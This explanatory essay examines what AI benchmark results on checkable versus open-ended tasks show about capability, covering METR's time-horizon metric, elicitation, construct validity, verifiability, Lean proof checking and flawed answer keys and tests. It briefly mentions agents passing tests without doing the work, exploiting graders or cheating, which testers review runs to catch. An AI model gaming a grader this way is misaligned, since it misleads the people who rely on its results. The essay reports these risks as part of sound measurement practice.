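# What AI results on checkable tasks and on open-ended tasks each show about capability

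## From a test score to a claim about capability

Developers, governments and independent testers learn what AI systems can do mostly by giving them tasks and scoring the results. A fixed procedure can score some tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests or solving an arithmetic problem with one answer. Other tasks, such as writing a research plan or a report, have many acceptable results, and someone has to judge how good each one is. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often look much stronger on tasks that a procedure can score. Researchers disagree about how much this difference reflects the models' abilities, the way developers train them, or the way testers grade the work.

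Two results from November 2026 seem to conflict. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, reports that the best public model succeeds roughly half the time on tasks with checkable answers that would take a skilled person about 27 hours. Two days earlier, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *Research acceleration* (2026), a post on how much coding systems speed up its own research. Those systems finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The two figures differ in their tasks, their graders and the success rates they refer to. People disagree on how to interpret the gap,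 as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes.

### Tasks, graders and human baselines

A task consists of instructions and any files the system needs to start. In one METR task, the system receives example files, must work out the rules for converting data from one format to another, and must write a short Python program that does the conversion. The grader turns the output into a score. It can be a test suite, an answer key, a program that checks proofs, a human expert, or another language model. A task is checkable if a procedure fixed before the attempt can mark the output right or wrong and gives the same verdict whoever runs it. A task is open-ended if many outputs would be acceptable and no such procedure exists. A benchmark is a collection of tasks with their graders and a rule for combining the scores.

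*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out METR's method and reports tests of 13 models on 170 tasks, all scored automatically. Most of the tasks return a pass or fail. Others return a number, such as the error of a model that the system has trained. For these, the team set a threshold at about human level and counted any performance below it as a failure, so a system that gets most of the way to the threshold scores the same as one that does nothing.

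Most of the recent results concern agents, which are language models that act in steps with tools. A language model by itself only produces text, so a surrounding program (the scaffold) runs each command the model writes and returns the result. The model then chooses its next step.

The human baseline is the score or time people achieve on the same tasks under the same grader. For most of the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues used timings from professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who worked in the same environment as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing quickly. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The baseline depends heavily on who is timed. When the team timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained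 the code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a guide to the measurements, therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, rather than for someone who knows the project.

### Capability and performance

Testers observe a system's performance, which is what it did on particular tasks under particular conditions, and from that they infer its capability, which is what it can do. The inference depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, budget and attempts that testers use to draw out the system's best performance. Kwa and colleagues found that two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1, seemed to struggle with tools in the standard scaffold, so the team gave them a slightly different one. Both models would probably have scored lower with the standard scaffold.

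METR currently tests a new model in two stages. Staff first try it on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run it six times on each task in a separate test set, with limits on time and on how much text it may produce. Afterwards they check whether the limits were high enough for the model to finish, and whether it passed any task by exploiting the grader.

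The relation can be put in symbols. Let $S(m, T, e)$ be the average score of model $m$ on tasks $T$ when testers run it in manner $e$. A test reports this number for one $e$, or a few. The capability of the model within a budget $B$ is the best score that any affordable manner of running it would produce:

$$C_B(m, T) = \max_{e \,\in\, E_B} S(m, T, e)$$

Nobody can try every $e$, so a poor score does not rule out higher capability. A good score sets a lower bound on capability if the grader is sound and luck played little part. Any claim about capability must also include the budget, since a model may be able to do with a thousand dollars of computing what it cannot do with ten.

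A system that succeeds on one try in five will succeed at least once in ten tries 89% of the time, if the tries are independent. This is useful only if someone or something can pick out the successful attempt. On a checkable task the grader can do this, provided the user has it, but on an open-ended task somebody must read all ten attempts. In practice the tries are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that an agent's repeated runs at one task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected from independent runs. Extra attempts therefore improve the chance of success less than the calculation for independent tries suggests.

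### The time horizon

METR condenses an agent's passes and failures into a length of time. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so the model has a 50% chance of success on a task as long as its horizon. Because the formula takes the difference of two logarithms, only the ratio of $t$ to $h$ matters. The fitting procedure finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed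 results most probable, and it gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

Take a model with a horizon of four hours. With natural logarithms and $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to $p = h/(h+t)$, and a one-hour task comes out at $4/(4+1)$, or 80%. A steeper curve, with $\beta = 2$, has the same 50% point and quite different values elsewhere:

| Human time for the task | Success if β = 1 | Success if β = 2 |
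|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 6% |

The 80% horizon is one hour on the shallow curve and two hours on the steep one. METR (2026), a research note on METR's modelling assumptions, gives the horizon for any success rate $p$ as $h(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. A slope near 1 is realistic for at least one model. Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, has a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%.

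The same calculation roughly measures the gap between the two November results. With $h$ at 27 hours and $\beta$ still at 1, the predicted chance of success on a three-hour task is 90%, compared with the 46% that OpenAI estimated for tasks of about that length. A shallower slope would lower the 90% somewhat, but hardly to 46%.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's guide, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

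Since $h$ comes from a fitted curve, results on tasks far from the horizon can move it, sometimes in the wrong direction. METR's research note gives an example with Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model at about 12 hours. Changing the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its estimated horizon to 9 hours, even though this record was better than the real one. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. According to the note, the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

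The human completion times add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. Horizons are therefore a better guide to how fast models improve than to whether a given model can do a day's work. Long horizons are the hardest to measure because there have been few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took people eight hours or more, and by May METR was warning in its guide that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

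### Construct validity

Psychologists had this problem long before anyone tested language models. They cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, and they have no agreed standard for checking a test of either. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that testers define the supposed attribute, called the construct, say how it should relate to things they can observe, and then check whether the scores fit those relationships. Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, so the same scores can support one conclusion but not another. He also noted that an interpretation can go wrong because the test leaves out part of the construct or because the scores vary for reasons unrelated to it.

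Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025 and found recurring weaknesses in how their makers defined what to measure, chose the tasks and scored the answers.

Nguyen and Fithian apply the idea to the time horizon. They assume that the tasks represent real ones, that a single number for difficulty and another for ability describe the results well, and that "human time" means the same thing from task to task. They then examine whether human time predicts which tasks an AI will fail, and whether equal jumps in the horizon always mean equal gains in ability. Human time predicts failure well over the whole suite, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than shorter ones. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore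 a much smaller gain than the rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. They see no reason to expect tasks longer than the present ones to follow the same pattern. Because they assume that the tasks are representative, their statistics don't settle that question, which is the subject of most of the dispute over checkable tasks.

### The argument from a score, and its mirror

A capability claim is a statement about what a system can do beyond the tasks in the test. "The model passed 80% of these one-hour tasks" is a record of performance; "the model can do an hour of a programmer's work" is a capability claim. To get from a score on checkable tasks to such a claim takes four premises:

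1. A pass means that the work is right.
2. The scored tasks represent the work named in the claim.
3. Ability shown where results can be checked is also present where they cannot.
4. The conditions of the test match those of the claim.

Therefore the score supports the claim.

The first premise, about the grader, fails when the tests are too weak to catch a fault or when an agent passes them without doing the job, so METR's staff review suspicious runs by hand. The second premise is about sampling. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

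Carry-over, the subject of the third premise, requires a different remedy from a sampling problem. If a benchmark lacks legal or medical tasks, its makers can add some, but adding more checkable tasks will never cover tasks that have no check. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, calls carry-over the central question about METR's November results. One reason to doubt carry-over is that developers improve models at coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, and that method is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction.

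The fourth premise covers tools, budget, human help and, above all, background knowledge. METR writes its tasks to be self-contained so that they are fair to both agents and contractors, but an employee's task usually depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project.

How much the premises matter depends on the claim. The claim that a model can do research needs all four to hold well, while the narrower claim that it can write self-contained programs of a certain length, for users who will supply tests, hardly needs carry-over.

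Critics of benchmark results often reason in the opposite direction, from poor scores on open-ended tasks to a lack of ability. Their argument has premises of its own:

1. A rejection or a low mark means that the work was inadequate.
2. The judged tasks represent the open-ended work named in the claim.
3. The shortfall comes from a lack of the ability in question, and not from something else that the tasks demanded.
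4. The conditions gave the system a fair chance to show what it can do.

Therefore the system lacks the ability.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that charts built on METR's time horizons badly mislead readers about what AI can do now. The conclusion may be right, but it assumes that when an agent fails at a delegated task, the failure shows a lack of capability. An agent can also fail because nobody told it what a colleague would have known, or because the task was impossible for anyone, an objection Naam takes up in an addendum.

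One sound success shows that a system has an ability under at least one set of conditions, whereas a failure shows only that this way of running the system did not bring the ability out. Anyone who argues from failure to inability therefore has to show that the elicitation was good. A manager deciding whether to give an agent a piece of work next week does not need to show this. The decision depends on how the agent performs under the manager's own conditions, and a low success rate on similar work, run in the same way, measures that directly.

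## What makes a task checkable or open-ended

The arguments from high scores and from low scores both depend on a distinction between tasks that a procedure can grade and tasks that someone has to judge. Many tasks don't fit neatly into either category. A change to a shared program may pass every test and still cause trouble for the people who maintain it. A proof written in ordinary English is either valid or invalid, but no fixed procedure can determine which.

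### The parts of checkability

A task is checkable if testers set a marking procedure in advance and that procedure gives the same verdict no matter who applies it. The procedure may be slow, costly or inaccurate. A task is still checkable if its test suite misses serious faults, although passing the suite proves less.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify and therefore, in his view, easy to train a model on. People agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, and many checks can run at once. The result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, gives similar conditions and adds that the task must be resettable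 for a new attempt.

The time one check takes doesn't determine how long a thousand checks take. A company with enough computers can run a thousand hour-long simulations at once, while a specialist who marks an essay in ten minutes would need about 167 hours to mark a thousand.

A check is repeatable if it gives the same verdict on the same output each time. Ivan Bercovich's *Good Benchmarks* (2026) is a guide based on work for Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. He expects a check to run hundreds of times without a crash or a timeout. A repeatable check can still be uninformative. For example, a check that only looked for a file with the right name would be perfectly repeatable but reveal almost nothing about the file's contents. Low noise, in Wei's sense, means that the verdict goes up and down with the quality of the work.

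A pass-or-fail check can hide progress because it gives no partial credit. For *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a researcher gave 12 models three attempts each at reproducing an experiment from a 2018 paper, in which two programs argue over which digit an image shows by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, rose from GPT-3.5 onward. The earliest attempts were so poor that no check could have ranked them, so the task would have looked impossible to verify. The researcher wrote the requirements, and a single task doesn't show how common the effect is.

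### Solving a task and verifying a solution

A Sudoku takes many trial steps to solve but little time to check. Wei calls this difference in effort the asymmetry of verification, and it varies widely between tasks. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

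The 900-digit sum is still fully checkable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) classes a task as fully verifiable when the input completely determines the output, since a checker can then recompute the answer and compare. A task can therefore be checkable even if checking the answer takes as much work as finding it. Easier checking matters when testers want to check thousands of outputs, or when they couldn't have found the answer themselves.

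Testers can make answers easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand. Wei's examples are an answer key for a competition problem and a set of test cases for a coding problem. Preparation sometimes helps only a little. If the task is "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players speeds up marking, but the marker still has to look up anyone who isn't on it.

An answer key also requires somebody to know the answer already, which rules it out for unsolved problems. For some of these, the solver can supply evidence that makes the answer quick to check. The mathematician John D. Cook (2024) gives the example of prime numbers in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computing, but the result can include a certificate that others can verify quickly. It is harder to certify that a problem has no solution, because a failed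 search may only mean that nobody searched hard enough.

How easily a task can be checked also depends on what the checker knows. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested language models as checkers of solutions and found that some kinds of task, such as Sudoku, are easier to verify than others. Checking a factual answer from memory takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it, but a person with an encyclopedia could check the same fact in a minute.

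Even two answers to the same question can take different amounts of work to check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how language models respond when users insist on an answer, defines the difficulty of rejecting a claim about a logic puzzle as roughly the smallest number of clues that contradict it. Suppose a user claims that the Dane owns the dog. A single clue that the Swede owns the dog is enough to reject the claim, but if the clues only place the Dane in the red house and the dog in the blue one, it takes two. Similarly, a marker can reject an essay that is meant to be accurate after finding one false statement, but has to check every statement to pass it.

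People who disagree about whether a kind of work is easy to verify may have different claims in mind. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. In *What's Easy Now?*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, expects websites to remain hard for coding agents because people must judge whether a site is easy to use, and people are slow and inconsistent. Visitors can see within minutes that the buttons work, but whether most users will find the site easy to use is a different claim. Whether the site is secure is a third, and an ordinary visitor can't check it.

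### Four properties that are not checkability

Exam questions tend to be checkable, well specified, short and fairly easy, with a single right answer. Other tasks combine these properties in different ways.

A task is well specified if its description settles what a correct result looks like. As a rough standard, Bercovich suggests that if two experts each read the description and write a check, any solution that passes one check should pass the other. Many checkable tasks would not meet this standard. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real open-source software, a repair succeeds if it passes the project's tests. *SpecGuard* (2026) classified 349 SWE-bench tasks with a disputed test and found that in 51 of them, or 15%, the test checked behaviour that the task description did not settle. Anyone who runs such a test on the same repair gets the same result, but an agent has to guess what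 the test requires.

The instruction "write a program that never stops" has the opposite problem. It is exact, and a beginner can follow it in two lines of code, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Testers could make the task checkable by also requiring a formal proof that the program never stops, but that would make the task harder.

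A task's length doesn't determine whether it is checkable. METR's November results include checkable tasks that take skilled people more than 20 hours. Choosing a title for a novel may take five minutes, but no procedure can grade the choice.

Checkable tasks aren't always easy, either. Splitting a very large number into its prime factors can take an enormous amount of computing, while checking the factors takes one multiplication. Writing a friendly birthday message is easy but has no fixed check. Bercovich warns that some apparently hard tasks are trivial once the author specifies them properly. If an agent fails because it wrote a dollar sign where the test expected a plain number, the failure shows only that it didn't guess the format.

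A checkable task can also have any number of right answers. Many programs sort a list correctly, and one set of tests can accept all of them. The question of what Julius Caesar ate on the morning of his tenth birthday has one right answer, and nobody can check it. It is neither checkable nor open-ended, since an open-ended task has many acceptable outputs. The two terms cover most of the tasks that testers care about, but not all tasks.

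### Kinds of hard-to-verify task

*benchmarking real work*, a proposal for testing agents on tasks that engineers have just finished, separates two reasons why work is hard to evaluate: the goal may be unclear, or the goal may be clear and success hard to establish. Each can arise in several ways. With a clear goal, the trouble may be any of these:

- The check takes a lot of labour, as when someone must read a data-processing program line by line.
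- The result arrives late. A company can compare a strategy memo's predictions with events, but only months afterwards.
- Failures stay hidden. Brooker's example is a program that does several things at once and silently corrupts data while it runs.
- The claim is negative, such as "this software has no security holes", and no search feels complete.
- Few people have the knowledge. Bercovich notes that specialised-sounding work can fool a reviewer from outside the field.

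With an unclear goal, the causes are different:

- The person who sets the task has a standard but can't state it in advance. Brooker describes feedback on software architecture as being of the "I know it when I see it" kind.
- People's tastes differ, as they do over how to make a game more fun.
- The work is an argument that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle, such as a proposed definition of fairness.

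These kinds overlap, and one project can contain several of them. The most important difference for measuring capability is between tasks that take a lot of resources to check and tasks that have no agreed standard to check against.

When a check is expensive but has an agreed standard, testers can pay for a correct verdict. They can commission full fact-checks of 50 essays, run a cheaper automatic check on the same essays, and count the disagreements to estimate how far to trust the automatic check on the next thousand. Without an agreed standard, they have no correct verdict to compare with. They can still add judges to make the average score more precise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent judges has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Going from four judges to a hundred makes the average five times more precise, but $\sigma$,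 the disagreement between individuals, stays the same. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* treats subjective disagreement as noise, which makes sense when one label is correct and some judges miss it, but disagreement about a short story is part of how readers respond to it.

Expense still keeps many tasks out of benchmarks. *benchmarking real work* suggests that the total grading effort over a task's lifetime should be about the same as the effort of having a person do the task once for the human baseline. If each grade takes 5% of that effort, the task can be graded 20 times. For a 40-hour task, that means two hours per grade. METR runs each model six times on each task, so 20 grades would be enough for only three models. Clear failures take less time to grade than borderline cases, and an engineer who has just done the same work can judge an agent's version faster than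 a newcomer.

When grading is expensive, the problem is that evaluators can grade only a limited sample of answers, which more money can reduce. But a claim about tasks with no agreed standard depends on whether results from other tasks carry over to them.

### Three jobs for experts

"Expert-verified" can mean that experts wrote a task's answer key or tests, that they checked the key or tests, or that they judged a system's output. Strictly, an expert-verified task is a checkable task whose key or tests experts have examined in advance. A benchmark can therefore qualify even if no expert has read a model's answers.

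Whoever writes a task's answer key decides which answers count as correct. Bercovich wants task writers to be able to explain every step from the instructions to the accepted answer, without relying on facts that the instructions leave out. Tests built around the writer's own solution tend to reject other correct solutions.

Checking an answer key takes a second person who knows the subject. GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions from late 2023, had many experts review each question and try out one another's, according to Epoch AI's *are ai benchmarks doomed*. The trials showed that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. A physicist's failure is evidence that a question is hard, but confirming the answer takes another chemist. Bercovich reports that an earlier generation of Terminal Bench assigned reviewers at random, and they tidied up tasks whose underlying idea was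 bad. Reviewers now have to be able to solve the task themselves. They must also foresee the unusual ways an agent might reach the answer or cheat.

Experts write and check an answer key once, before any attempt, and a program can then use it to grade any number of outputs. When experts judge each output directly, as maintainers do when they decide whether to accept a code change, they have to repeat the work for every attempt. They can notice faults that nobody anticipated, but a different expert might have decided otherwise.

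### Borderline cases

Mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid. But a proof in ordinary prose skips steps, and a reader has to decide whether each gap is harmless. Competent readers can disagree, at least for a while, so the task is open-ended by the definition, although nearly all of the difficulty is the time and effort of checking. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) points out that proof assistants such as Lean can verify proofs. These programs check every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the solver must submit the proof in that language, the task becomes checkable. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

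"Make this program faster" is a vague task until testers choose a machine, a set of inputs and a minimum improvement, and require the program's results to stay the same. They can then score the task by timing the program, which also shows how much the speed changed. Brooker finds agents very good at such work where good benchmarks exist. The remaining problem is noise. If single timings vary by 5%, testers cannot detect a 2% improvement from one run, but the average of 100 independent runs varies by only about 0.5%.

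A forecast that some event will happen within five years is checkable if the question defines the event. Marking it takes a minute, but testers may have to wait five years to do so. Many forecasters give a probability, such as 70%, which a single outcome can't prove right or wrong, but a fixed rule can still score it. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Luck has a large effect on a single score, so testers need many forecasts, preferably on questions that resolve sooner.

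A short story takes only minutes to read, and a program can check its length. But careful readers differ on its quality, and spending more on evaluation would not settle the disagreement. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) notes that tasks in subjective domains typically lack reference solutions and often rely on relative preferences. Readers may agree on which of two stories is better even if they disagree about whether either is good.

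A code change to a shared project combines a checkable task with an open-ended one. Tests can show whether a particular fault is gone. The maintainers also want the change to fit the project's design and be easy to modify later, but they have seldom written down all of these requirements. One engineer who commented on *benchmarking real work* wants to know whether a change will break and set off an alert at two in the morning. Tests can catch some of those failures in advance, but others appear only after months of use.

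| Task | Clarity of specification | Cost of verification | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up measured by a timer | High, given a set machine, inputs and target | Low: repeated automatic runs | Checkable |
| Forecast that resolves in five years | High, if the question defines the event | Little work, but a long wait | Checkable |
| Proof in ordinary prose | High | High: careful reading by specialists | Open-ended, but checkable in a formal language |
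| Code change to a shared project | Partial: many expectations are unwritten | Low for tests, high for review and later upkeep | Part checkable, part open-ended |
| Short story | Low | Low for one reader's opinion; no agreed verdict at any price | Open-ended |

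## What a passed check establishes

Inferring capability from a score assumes that a pass means the work is right. A grader can pass work that does not do what the task-setter wanted (a false pass) or reject work that does (a false fail). These errors shift the score in opposite directions, so an average can look about right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Proof checkers, answer keys and test suites are each prone to different errors.

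### Formal proofs

Proof assistants such as Lean, which check proofs written in a formal language, apply the strictest check in common use. A check in Lean goes through five steps:

1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean, using definitions from a library or new ones.
2. The solver, who may be a person or a model, writes a proof. Much of it consists of commands that make Lean fill in routine steps.
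3. Lean expands these commands into a full proof with every step spelled out.
4. A small program called the kernel applies fixed rules to confirm that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, and that the proof ends at the statement.
5. The tester confirms that the proof adds no axioms of its own and contains no "sorry", the keyword that stands in for a missing step.

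The kernel checks the finished proof no matter who or what wrote it, so a fault in the first draft or in the expansion can't produce a false pass. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that other programs can recheck an exported proof. A pass means the formal statement follows from the axioms in every case it covers, whereas a test suite tries only some cases.

The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. It passed only because of a kernel bug, according to the developers' account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Lean's release notes (2026) add that an independent checker did not have this bug, but that Kumar had shown how one proof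 could exploit separate bugs in both programs.

A second checker protects somewhat against kernel bugs but not against a formal statement that differs from the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short formal version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. People would notice this mistake because they could not prove the statement.

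A wrong formal statement is more dangerous when it can be proved. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* formalize the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd, but with the extra assumption that the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the assumptions cannot all hold, and any conclusion follows from them. Lean accepts a proof of this version, but the theorem gives no information about primes.

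Lean's kernel cannot detect a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended theorem because its only input is the formal statement and the proof. The intended theorem is in a paper or in someone's head. Translating it into Lean for comparison would not solve the problem, because that translation could also be wrong. A person therefore has to check the formal statement, and every definition it depends on, against the intended theorem.

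The amount a person must read to confirm what was proved varies enormously. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with about 13 million lines of code. Xena's author needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check the proof, but the theorem's statement takes only a line or two on top of Mathlib, a library that human experts have checked. The company Axiom produced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena argues that the best evidence that this statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, because a slip in one definition would probably have made the classification false and so impossible to prove. That reasoning works well for careless slips but doesn't rule out assumptions that can never hold.

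The theorem in the Lean file may also be weaker than the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code, without claiming that the code always stated the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem, according to Xena.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month is a subtler case. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting $n$ on-off switches to meet a list of conditions that each involve three switches. Roughly, it holds that the time needed must grow at least as fast as $2^{\delta n}$ for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic both found faster algorithms. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. Leaving out constant factors,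 the exponents are:

$$\text{paper: } \frac{n \log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean: } \frac{n\,(\log\log n)^2}{\sqrt{\log n}}$$

Both bounds, divided by $n$, shrink towards zero as $n$ grows, so either one refutes the hypothesis. However, the Lean check does not cover the faster running time, so anyone who uses that bound is relying on the paper.

A Lean proof need not follow the written proof. A model that translates a paper into Lean can repair a faulty step or replace the whole argument, and the result will still pass. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that passing the check may therefore give no confidence in the written argument. They find that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written one. They also show that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical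 prose, though a specialist can still check one short statement. Checking that statement and confirming that Lean's kernel accepts the proof is enough to establish that the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to reuse the paper's method also needs the written proof to be right.

Formalising a paper can still improve its prose by exposing errors. It exposed three in a draft of *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026), one involving a factor of 2 and two involving conditions on the variables. The formalisation did not cover the paper's running times.

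### Answer keys

Matching an answer key shows only that the final answer is correct. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. A model can likewise get the right number by extending a pattern from the first few cases of a problem, with no reason to think that the pattern continues.

Lucky guesses make up a larger share of passes on harder questions. Suppose a test has five options per question and a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. If it knows 60% of the answers, it scores about 68%, and about one pass in eight is a lucky guess. If it knows only 5%, it scores about 24%, and about four passes in five are lucky guesses.

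*Proof or Bluff?* (2025), by Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues, tested leading models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with experts grading full proofs instead of final answers. The models were tested within hours of the problems' release, too soon to have trained on solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points and every other model earned less than 5%, even though such models did well in competitions that grade only the final answer. The olympiad problems were also harder, so the change in grading explains only part of the drop.

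Models have improved a great deal since those low scores. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points for written proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by October 2026 models were settling research problems. But a correct final answer still doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

The answer key can be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of very hard academic questions. According to Epoch AI, its 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 specialists, who competed for a share of $500,000. In July 2025 the research non-profit FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. The benchmark's makers later put the figure for those subjects at about 18%.

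Part of the cause was probably how the makers chose questions. They kept only those that leading models had got wrong, and a model will nearly always be marked wrong on a question whose answer key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key and that models can answer 70% of the others. Out of 1,000 submissions, the filter removes 665 of the 950 sound questions and keeps all 50 bad ones, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 15%. Any benchmark that selects for difficulty in this way also raises its share of wrong keys.

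Wrong answer keys distort scores more as models improve. When the exam came out, the best model scored 8%, so almost every miss was on a question it couldn't answer. If 15% of the keys are wrong and a model never matches them, a model that scores 75% loses 15 points to wrong keys and only 10 to its own mistakes. The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026. The fewer wrong keys remain in this version, the more of the missing 32 points come from the model's own mistakes.

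### Unit tests

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It gives no information about other inputs. A leap-year function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass tests for 2023 and 2024 but wrongly identify 1900 as a leap year. More tests reduce the risk of missing such errors but don't eliminate it. A project's maintainers may also reject code that passes every test.

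Tests can be too strict as well. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, was for some time the standard test of how well models repair software. The model receives the reported fault and the project's code, but not the tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 were kept, so the benchmark is expert-verified in the strict sense.

In February 2026 the company that had organised that review abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

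- In 35.5% the tests demanded details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working repair with another name for the function failed at once.
- In 18.8% the tests covered extra work. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three.
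- In the remaining 5.1% the flaws were of other kinds.
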